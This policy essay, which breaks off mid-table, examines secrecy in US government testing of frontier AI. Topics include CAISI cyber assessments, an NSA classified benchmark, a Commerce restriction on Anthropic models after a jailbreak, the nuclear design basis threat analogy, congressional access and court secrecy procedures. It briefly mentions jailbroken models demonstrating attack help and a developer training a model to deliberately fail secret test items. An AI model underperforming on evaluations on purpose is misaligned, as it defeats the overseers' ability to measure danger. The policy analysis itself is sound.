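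Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had already removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with three companies.

But CAISI published at least two more assessments. The first, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8 but must have come out later, because it quotes a company valuation from July 17. It found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, was roughly as good at hacking as an American model released in February. The second, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23. The testers gave Kimi K3, another Chinese model, ten attempts at a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It succeeded once and completed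 17 of the 32 steps on average. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once it had a foothold in the network.

Both reports are about Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate in public. The instruction may have exempted them, or officials may have enforced it unevenly. CAISI published no such report on an American model, but it included American models' scores for comparison. In an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos, scored 57 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

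The Mythos score is much like what the NSA's benchmark is supposed to produce in secret. Testers had switched off some of the model's safeguards. CAISI could publish the score because the test uses flaws that already have fixes, so readers can learn how capable the model is without learning a new way to attack anyone. A secret benchmark would still be better at measuring how a model performs against flaws nobody has described in public.

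CAISI also found a way to publish results on biology. Its benchmark measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. CAISI doesn't explain this choice, but the choice avoids the difficulty with nuclear score sheets, because the score doesn't confirm that any answer is right. A model could therefore do badly on the test by giving long, confident and useless answers.

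By November the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had no permanent director, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The center also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center's more recent public work focuses on testing methods and includes little about particular models. In October, Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried about 30 models on it and that the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. In November, the center published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices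 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February 22. A regulator can learn from this work how to run a good test, but not how the newest models would perform on it.

### The directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos, according to Park (2026). The department used export-control law, which treats giving a foreigner access to a technology much like shipping it abroad. Anthropic switched off Fable 5, which it had released days earlier. A company that does not know its customers' nationalities has almost no other way to comply.

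The department did not publish its evidence. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the *Wall Street Journal*, told PBS that officials feared users could get around safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics were known. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic had dealt with by then.

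The department could act this way because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual duty to invite public comment and from most court review. An advantage of these exemptions is that the department can act quickly. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, describing it publicly while the model was still running would have been reckless.

That reason was much weaker once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Other developers still needed to know what kind of weakness would lead the government to shut down a model, and how easy a jailbreak had to be to count as one. Without that information, they could not check their own models for the same fault, and no one else could judge whether the department had treated Anthropic as it would treat a rival.

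### Hiding the benchmark and hiding the program

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing the test items would endanger real equipment and spoil the test. Tech Policy Press, which is critical of the order, accepts that publication could also let an enemy work out which attacks the government can detect. The enemy could then use only attacks that the government can't detect.

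These arguments don't justify hiding the framework. According to Mitchell, its defenders also cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The second reason is weak because agencies often publish drafts and revise them, as NIST is doing with its guidance on dangerous uses.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." The order likewise classifies only the benchmarking process. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) calls on officials to publish the evaluation criteria and the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art," and to restrict only information that would help someone carry out an attack.

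Parts of the framework may need to stay secret, such as where the government keeps unreleased models and how it guards them, because those details could help a thief. Officials could remove those passages and publish the rest.

The threshold is harder to assign to either the benchmark or the program, because it is a score on the NSA's test and also determines which models the program covers. Publishing the number would help developers aim just below it, but without any description of the threshold they would have to guess what to avoid. The NSA could keep the number secret and describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

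Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company that expects to reach the frontier next year cannot prepare for a review it knows nothing about. Londoño adds that people will suspect favoritism whatever the outcome of a secret review, and officials cannot disprove it without showing how they decided.

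### Whether an agency can make rules on secret evidence

So far the government has relied on a voluntary program and a directive to one company. A civilian agency would normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 to issue a rule binding on every developer. The agency publishes a proposal, invites anyone to comment, considers the comments and explains its final decision. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to overturn it as arbitrary.

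Courts have added a requirement that agencies disclose the technical studies behind a rule while people can still comment on them. The federal appeals court in Washington applied it in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission had allowed companies to send internet signals along power lines, and amateur radio operators complained of interference. The Commission relied on its staff's studies of the problem but released them only after it had made the rule, with passages blacked out. The court ruled that an agency cannot rely on part of a study and hide the rest, because the hidden part might count against the rule. It sent the rule back to the Commission.

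Suppose a civilian agency proposed to ban the sale of any model that succeeds on at least 60 percent of the flaws in a secret NSA test. The developer of the invented model M, which succeeded on 26 of 40, might want to object that the flaws were unusually easy or that the testers had made a mistake, but it could make neither objection without seeing the study. The FCC could correct its error by releasing its own staff's pages, but a civilian regulator has no power to declassify the NSA's study.

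The radio studies were not classified, so the court did not have to decide what happens when the evidence is. The duty is also open to challenge. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that the duty has little basis in the text of the Act. If the Supreme Court abolished it, agencies could more easily base a rule on a secret study, though they would still have to give reasons that a court could accept.

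The Act also lets an agency skip the notice and comments to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its choice of a threshold might qualify. But a Commerce Department rule on what American companies may sell to American customers looks much more like ordinary regulation. Before applying the foreign affairs exception, some courts require the government to show that public rulemaking would have clearly undesirable international consequences.

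The administration takes a broader view of the foreign affairs exception. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Judges don't have to agree, and even if they did, a rule about domestic sales would not obviously qualify. The exception also removes only the comment process, so a court could still review the rule.

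A safer course would be to use the secret finding as a reason to run an open test. If the NSA told a regulator that certain models could break into factory controllers, the regulator could commission a test on flaws that had already been fixed, publish the results and base its rule on them. CAISI's published scores show that this kind of test is practical. The regulator would have to actually rely on the published results, however. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived. An agency that privately relied on the NSA's finding but cited a weaker public study could lose in court for the same reason. The regulator would also lack public evidence for its rule if the open test failed to reproduce the secret result.

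### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has already written a public rule with secret details. The "design basis threat" rule describes the attackers a plant must be able to fight off. Plant owners need to know what to prepare for, but publishing the full description would tell terrorists how much force they need to overcome a plant's defenses.

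After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC strengthened the requirements through orders it sent to the plants in 2003. It withheld most of the details from the public, and critics objected that such a large change needed a public rulemaking. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to hold one and listed factors for it to consider. The NRC published a proposal, took comments and adopted the final rule in 2007.

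The public text describes the attackers in general terms. They are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed," and may attack in several groups at once. They have automatic weapons and explosives, and perhaps help from an employee. The plant must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. Separate documents specify details such as the number of attackers and the size of the bomb.

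Most of the details for power plants are Safeguards Information, an unclassified category that Congress created for the security arrangements of civilian nuclear facilities. Readers must normally pass a background check and have a need to know, but they don't need a clearance, so a plant can show the details to its guards and engineers without getting them all cleared.

The public part of the rule was detailed enough for people to argue about it without knowing how many attackers the secret documents specified. In the biggest dispute, campaigners wanted plants to defend themselves against attack from the air. The NRC refused, arguing that this was mainly a job for the military and the aviation authorities. The campaigners sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

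The part kept secret was more troublesome. The GAO, whose auditors could see the details, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had changed some recommendations, including those on which weapons the attackers would have, after the nuclear industry objected. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence. The GAO concluded that the process at least gave the appearance of industry influence. Without the GAO's access, the public would probably not have known to ask whether the industry had influenced the process.

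### What would carry over to AI

An AI rule could divide its contents in the same way.

| | Nuclear plants | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | The attackers' general skills and equipment, and the plant's duty to stop them | The abilities that make a model covered, the conditions of the test, who decides, what the developer must then do |
| Protected annex | Number of attackers, their weapons, size of bombs | The numerical threshold, the detailed scoring method, the test items |

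People could then comment on most of the questions that matter to them, including whether to exempt open models and whether to cover biological weapons as well as hacking. They could not comment on the quality of the test items, so auditors or outside experts with access would have to check the items and report on them.

The annex would need stricter limits on access than the NRC's. A plant operator can use the size of the truck bomb to build a better barrier, which is what the NRC wants, but a developer that knows the test items can train its model to deliberately fail or refuse them without making it less dangerous. Developers might therefore see the threshold and the method but not the items. The annex would also need updating more often, because AI capabilities grow much faster than the threat from truck bombs.

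The comparison works better for safeguards than for capabilities. The NRC specifies the kind of attacker a plant must withstand, and a regulator could do the same for jailbreaks. A public rule might require a model's safeguards to withstand a week of attempts by a skilled person with no inside help, while the annex would list the techniques testers would try. If such a rule had existed in June 2026, Anthropic would have known what its safeguards had to withstand, and its competitors could have understood from a one-line announcement why the government had acted.

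The NRC can enforce its rule because Congress gave it power over every civilian nuclear plant, and no plant can operate without its license. CAISI has no comparable power over AI companies, and Trump declined to create any in section 3 of his order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order's voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part. A secret annex to a voluntary program would have the same gaps, so a rule on the NRC's model would probably need a new law.

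## What Congress and state legislatures can learn

Members of Congress can see more classified findings than almost anyone else outside the executive branch, but most of their staff cannot. Members can seldom use what they learn from these findings to persuade colleagues or voters. State legislators have no right to see the findings.

### Who in Congress can read a finding

Members of Congress do not need clearances. Their office entitles them to classified information, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Representatives, unlike senators, must first swear not to disclose it without the House's authorization.

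The executive branch controls much of what members of Congress see because it holds the documents. POGO's *Access to Classified and Other Restricted Information* argues that the Constitution gives Congress a right to classified information and that courts have upheld that right. Presidents have long claimed final authority over who sees national security secrets. The two branches usually negotiate rather than sue, so a member's access to a particular AI finding depends partly on how much pressure the member can apply.

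Members rely on aides to read long documents and explain them, and the aides do need clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) gives the limits for aides in a member's own office:

| | Representative | Senator |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides | 2 | 2, or 3 for senators on certain committees |
| Access to intelligence compartments | Forbidden | No ban listed |
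| Waiver of the limit | None listed | From the majority or minority leader |

The House could have about 880 cleared personal aides, but none of them could read a finding held in an intelligence compartment. If the NSA keeps its AI benchmark in such a compartment, representatives have to rely on committee staff for help understanding it.

Each committee's chair decides which staff positions need a clearance, and neither chamber publishes a count. The Senate allows an extra cleared aide to members of Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and two appropriations subcommittees. The Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST and therefore CAISI, is not on the list. In the House, the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the largest AI developers, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both committees can have cleared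 staff, but an aide who also works in a member's office counts as personal staff and cannot have access to compartmented information.

The intelligence committees have secure rooms and staff who handle secrets every day, and they also write some AI law. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chair, pointed out in *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) that the committee's last three annual intelligence bills had contained proposals similar to the June order.

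A representative from another committee can ask the House Intelligence Committee for a finding. The chair decides, after consulting the senior member of the other party, and can offer the full document, part of it, a briefing or nothing. The committee also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and the executive branch can ask it to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee is less restrictive and promises access in its rules to any representative who asks and has a need to know.

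Officials sometimes withhold information even from most members of the intelligence committees. They may disclose some covert operations only to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. An AI test is not a covert operation, but by custom officials can also limit other very sensitive intelligence to the four senior committee members. They might do this with a test result based on software flaws that the NSA uses for spying.

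Such a briefing can be nearly useless to a member who is not a specialist. In 2003 officials told Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about a secret warrantless surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and so could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. A senator hearing about M's 26 successful break-ins would need someone to ask whether the 40 flaws were typical.

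### Briefings, annexes and auditors

Congress hears about advanced models from the companies as well as from the government. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about their new hacking-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it briefed several other committees that week. Even in a detailed briefing, a company chooses what to present about its own product, and staff who have not seen the government's results cannot easily tell what it left out.

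Another briefing that month seems to have moved members more. They watched demonstrations of how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters afterwards that it was "very scary" and that the models needed guardrails. Representative Andy Ogles noted that most of what they saw was easy to get off the shelf. Members were able to use the demonstrations in their arguments the same day because they could describe what they had seen.

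A new AI safety caucus in the House may produce more such sessions. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed it in November to hear from developers, independent experts and officials. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so this one will depend on what those speakers choose to share.

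Congress can also include classified material in its legislation. The annual intelligence authorization act has a public text and a classified annex containing budgets and instructions to agencies. The public text can give parts of the annex legal force by referring to them. Congress could use an annex to require the NSA to send its scores to particular committees every month, without revealing publicly which abilities the agency measures. Members can read the annex in a secure room before they vote.

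Many members of Congress won't go to a secure room to read a classified annex. Before the 2002 vote to authorize war in Iraq, the intelligence agencies gave Congress a 92-page assessment of Iraq's weapons. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. An annex of AI test scores would probably have few more readers, so the committee's staff would largely determine what other members understood.

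Agencies often report to Congress in a similar form, with an unclassified report and an optional classified annex. In an example from POGO (2020), a House committee asked how long its staff waited for clearances. The public report was to contain the average and median times, while the annex could break them down by level of clearance. An AI report could state how many models had passed the threshold and put the scores in the annex. However, officials can put almost everything in the annex unless Congress specifies what must be public.

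The GAO has a broad legal right to agencies' records and employs auditors with security clearances, so it could examine how CAISI or the NNSA chose its tests and publish an unclassified version of its conclusions. It would have more trouble examining the NSA, because it cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service, which writes background reports for members, has no comparable power to demand records and works mostly from public material.

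### What a briefed member may say

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from being questioned "in any other Place" about what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing and put them into its record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected him and the aide who helped him for what happened at the hearing, but not for their arrangements with a private publisher.

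A senator could therefore read out M's score, or even the 40 flaws, on the Senate floor without facing prosecution. The Senate could still censure or expel the senator, or remove them from a committee. Agencies might also tell that committee less in the future. The clause would not protect a senator who gave the same score to a reporter.

Both chambers of Congress can lawfully release classified information. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to publish it and notify the president, who has five days to object. If the president objects, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump allowed that release, but when the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, he refused at first, and it came out about two weeks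 later with passages blacked out. A committee trying to publish an AI finding that embarrassed the president would probably face a similar delay.

Most members therefore keep quiet. They can vote on what they know and urge officials to declassify it, but they cannot give colleagues their best reason for a bill. Discussing published information can also be risky for them. A member who has only read M's score in a newspaper can repeat it freely, but one who also saw it in a secure room may confirm a leak by mentioning it.

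### Ron Wyden's warnings

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon spent two years trying to warn the public about a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that he could not reveal. Section 215 of the act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted the government's argument that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country could count as relevant, because investigators might need to search them later. Under that interpretation, the NSA was collecting records of who called whom, when and for how long.

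Wyden knew this because he sat on the Intelligence Committee. In May 2011, as Congress prepared to extend the provision, he told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He and Senator Mark Udall proposed requiring officials to disclose the interpretation, then withdrew the proposal in return for a promise of hearings. The Senate approved the extension 72 to 23.

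In principle, other members could have found out what he meant, because the administration had sent the intelligence committees a classified paper about the program for all members to read. The Senate committee offered the 2011 version to every senator, but the House committee did not pass it on to every representative, so some voted on the extension without having had the chance to read it.

In March 2012, Senators Wyden and Udall wrote to the Attorney General that there was a significant gap between what most Americans thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed it allowed. That December, the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment to make officials disclose more of the secret court's important rulings. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans.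 Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying why.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the program. Weeks later, after a 67 to 32 vote in the Senate, Congress ended the bulk collection and required officials to review the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's significant opinions for public release.

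The facts about the program had not changed much between the votes, but legislators could now discuss it and voters could complain about it. Before the leak, Wyden's hints had led journalists and civil liberties groups to sue for the secret interpretation, but the suits did not uncover it in time.

A senator who thought the NSA had set its AI threshold too high would face much the same difficulty. The senator could say that people would be alarmed to learn what a model must do before it counts as covered. The NSA could reply that the threshold was sensible, and nobody without access would know whom to believe. But independent testers can examine a model once it is on sale, so they could follow up a senator's hint in a way that nobody outside the government could with the phone records.

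### The letters of 2026

Members of Congress who could get classified answers have been asking for public ones. On June 26, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about the reported instruction that CAISI stop publishing. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's role in protecting networks but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". No public evidence connects CAISI's two July reports to his request.

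On August 3, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine requests, including:

- the standards for deciding that a model is a national security risk
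- which officials decide, and under what legal authority
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can respond to an adverse decision or appeal it
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to allow

The senators did not ask for any model's score or for the test items. Officials could answer nearly all of their questions in public, and the numerical threshold is the main detail that might belong in the annex. The senators also argued that when the executive branch uses powers Congress gave it, as the Commerce Department did in restricting Anthropic's models, it must keep Congress informed.

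Warner, Budd, Gillibrand and Kelly all sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so they were well placed to press for a classified briefing. Their requests for something public suggest that they lacked more than access. Partisan motives could help explain the Democrats' letter, which also attacked a Republican administration, and Senator Gillibrand's office called current policy "a disaster", but they do not explain Budd's letter.

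Neither letter appears to have received a public reply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, however, reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits, according to Fortune (2026), citing *Politico*. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds that the companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and that the White House agreed. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote again in October to ask how much influence the industry had had.

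Senator Todd Young, a Republican, wrote to Secretary of State Rubio in September asking for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Such talks would help officials understand the threat, but Congress would learn about them only if someone reported back.

A coalition of advocacy groups went further in a September letter to the Senate, writing that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do (ARI (2026)). The claim is too strong for the committees that received the April briefings, but it fairly describes many other members, who have to vote on the same bills.

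### Reporting duties in pending bills

Several bills would give Congress more findings to read. A House Science Committee (2026) draft of H.R. 9363 would let AI companies agree to classified or unclassified evaluations of their models. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department start a testing program within 90 days, with some tests classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki provides for classified assessments by independent third parties and requires the department to help Congress determine whether AI systems could exceed human control. The department could meet that requirement by reporting scores and trends, but it could also do so with a few general paragraphs.

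The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead have an independent auditor check each large developer every year, and the developer would publish the audit report with sensitive passages removed. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive the report (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). Because the audits would examine companies' compliance rather than repeat the NSA's tests, many of the findings would not need to be classified.

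By December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. SAFE would also put government testers inside the companies, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

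A regulator with its own testers would give the commerce and science committees a source of findings besides the NSA. Congress would still have to decide which results the regulator must report and in what form. A useful clause would require the regulator to publish each verdict and the yearly trend in scores, and would let it withhold, in an annex, only details that could help an attacker.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will choose the committee chairs, who decide which staff need clearances and can usually issue subpoenas. Officials may then find it harder to ignore Warner and Gillibrand. A subpoena for a classified benchmark could still lead to months of argument over executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential.

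### State legislators and the Becker declaration

State legislators lack the access to classified information that members of Congress have, and the Speech or Debate Clause does not protect them. Under a 2010 executive order, federal agencies can show classified information to governors who sign a nondisclosure agreement. Other state officials can get a clearance, normally up to Secret, if a federal agency sponsors them. A legislator with a clearance still could not explain classified findings to colleagues before a vote.

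Some legislators learn from each other instead. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a private group chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democrats from several states share bill language and discuss industry lobbying. The chat can help members draft better bills, but it can't provide knowledge that none of them has.

Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, described the problem under oath on August 30, 2026, in support of a lawsuit seeking the framework. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026) focuses on SB 813, a bill he had voted for that would create a state commission and a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI systems. Developers could choose whether to seek certification. Becker contrasted the bill's public drafts, hearings and votes with the federal framework, which is also voluntary but which no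 California legislator could read.

Becker claimed that the secrecy harmed the legislature in three ways. First, he said, legislators "cannot harmonize" a state system with a federal one they cannot see. SB 813's organizations might set standards for cybersecurity, models that act on their own, and exfiltration (the theft or escape of a model or its data). He could not tell whether federal officials already covered the same subjects.

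Publishing the framework would prevent most of this harm. California could use the same definitions, avoid duplicate tests and see which models the federal program leaves out. Preventing the rest would require disclosing part of the secret finding. Suppose a California organization tests model M on 40 flaws that manufacturers have already fixed. M succeeds on 20 and gets a certificate, because the organization's limit is 24. But M has also succeeded on 26 of the NSA's secret flaws, so the agency labels it covered. Buyers could then see a state certificate for a model that the federal government considers dangerous.

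The organization could notice the conflict from the verdict on M alone, without knowing the NSA's exact threshold. With verdicts on a dozen models, it could adjust its own test until its results mostly matched the verdicts. That many verdicts would roughly reveal the threshold, so the NSA might prefer to describe it in words from the start.

Becker also complained about preemption. He noted that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but federal officials still suggested some state laws might be invalid, and the Justice Department had joined a case against another state's AI law. Legislators were therefore writing SB 813 without knowing whether it conflicted with the federal framework.

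The text would show them whether the two systems conflict in practice, but it could not settle the legal question. A voluntary framework does not normally override state law. The bigger risks to state laws come from acts of Congress, binding federal rules and the courts, and knowing the NSA's threshold would not help with any of them. The risk from Congress has changed even without disclosure. The Office of Representative Obernolte presented the July FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, but according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws.

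His last complaint was that he could not do his job as chair of a committee on technology and the economy. In June, Anthropic, a California company, had about 90 minutes' notice to shut off its models. Constituents asked him which federal rules applied, whether it could happen again and on what criteria. The framework would help him answer the first question but probably not the others, because the Commerce Department acted under export-control law, nearly two months before the framework was finished. To answer those, he would need the department to explain how serious a jailbreak must be before it restricts a model. The department could do that without revealing the jailbreak or the NSA's threshold.

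Much of what Becker wanted may be unclassified. When the White House finished the framework, an official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials could mark any sensitive passages as controlled unclassified information and still show them to state legislators.

Becker also warned that documents released after the session ended could not inform its votes. California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after August 31 in even-numbered years, and the plaintiffs filed his declaration on September 1. By then, disclosure could help only with later bills and with carrying out any laws that had passed.

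## How courts and freedom-of-information requests treat secret evidence

Federal judges, like members of Congress, can see classified information without a clearance, although their clerks need one. Judges can also order the government to hand over documents. But a court normally lets each side see and answer the other's evidence, and that is difficult when the evidence is secret.

Suppose the government banned sales of the hypothetical model M because, in testing, it broke in through 26 of the 40 secret flaws. M's developer sues, suspecting that the testers left a password on the isolated network. The developer's chance of proving this depends on which procedure the court uses to handle the test report.

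### Private review by the judge

When a judge examines evidence away from the public, the review is "in camera", Latin for "in a chamber". If the judge also excludes the other side, it is "ex parte", or one-sided. In M's case, the judge would read the report and could question the agency's staff, but would not hear from the developer's engineers. A judge with no background in network security could easily miss the password.

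President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not the classified evidence. An AI developer with the same right might learn little more than the verdict if officials had classified the score and the method.

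### The state secrets privilege

In a civil case, the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security, sometimes without reading the evidence. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence. The case continues without it, or ends if the secret is too central to the case to avoid.

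The Supreme Court set out this procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report. The Court accepted the refusal without looking at the report. When the families obtained it decades later, they found references to missing heat shields in the engines but no details of the secret equipment. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that an enemy could have learned something about the aircraft even from a report like this.

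The state secrets privilege can also hurt the government. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, claiming that the companies building it were in default. The companies replied that the government had failed to share stealth technology they needed. The courts could not examine that defense without exposing secrets, so in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court granted neither side's claim. The government could not recover about $1.35 billion it had paid, and the companies could not collect a further $1.2 billion.

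If the government claimed the privilege over M's test, the developer could not search the attack logs for the password, and the government could not use the score to defend its ban. An agency that cannot win without its secret finding will therefore prefer to show it to the judge privately.

### Substitute summaries in criminal cases

Prosecutors cannot convict someone on a report that only the judge has read, because defendants have a constitutional right to confront the evidence against them. Defendants who know secrets have sometimes threatened to reveal them at trial, forcing the government to either risk disclosure or drop the case. In 1980 Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act so that judges could settle these disputes before trial.

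When the defense is entitled to classified documents, prosecutors can ask the judge privately for permission to delete passages or provide a summary. Defense lawyers with clearances usually see what remains. They must then tell prosecutors which secrets they intend to use at trial, and the judge decides in a closed hearing which are relevant. Prosecutors can offer to replace each relevant secret with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge must accept a substitute that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If no substitute meets that standard and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges, but can choose a lesser penalty such as dismissing only some of them.

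Suppose prosecutors charged an engineer with selling the 40 flaws. They might describe one to the jury as "a flaw that lets an outsider take control of a common router". That would probably be enough if the engineer claimed someone else had sold it. But if he claimed a magazine had already published the flaw, the jury would need a fuller description to compare with the magazine's.

Thomas Drake, an NSA official, faced ten serious charges connected with classified documents. In 2011, after the judge rejected some proposed substitutes for classified evidence, prosecutors withdrew evidence that they said would reveal the NSA's interest in a particular telecommunications technology. They dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to misusing a government computer.

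The Act does not cover civil cases. A judge hearing the suit over M could ask the government to give the developer's cleared lawyers access, but the agency would probably reply that it alone decides who has a need to know.

### The surveillance court's outside lawyers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approved the collection of phone records, ordinarily hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside lawyers and experts who are eligible for security clearances. The judges must appoint a panel member when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find it inappropriate. Panel members can be specialists in communications technology as well as law.

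In 2015 one of these lawyers, Amy Jeffress, challenged the rules under which the FBI searched intercepted messages for evidence of ordinary crimes. The judge upheld the rules but, apparently because of her arguments, ordered the FBI to report certain searches to the court.

An outside expert of this kind could ask how the NSA built its test network and might find the password. But these lawyers assist the court and have no client. They could not get the developer's help interpreting M's logs without revealing secrets.

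### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts can hold closed hearings in civil cases under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The government's opponent and their lawyers leave the room, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate stays to represent the opponent's interests. The judge can rely on the secret evidence and may write two judgments, one open and one closed.

Special advocates can argue that evidence is weak or that the government should disclose more of it. They can talk to the person they represent before reading the secret material, but afterwards they need the court's permission. They have long complained that in practice they cannot call their own expert witnesses, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute over an AI test.

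In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects whom the government had placed under severe restrictions must be told enough of the allegations to give their special advocate useful instructions, even if the government would prefer to keep everything secret. Such a summary could be very useful to M's developer. If the developer learned only that M had logged in to some machines with a valid password, it could tell the advocate to ask where the password came from. But British judges do not require a summary in every kind of case.

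| Procedure | Who sees the secret evidence | Who can contest it | Can the court rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
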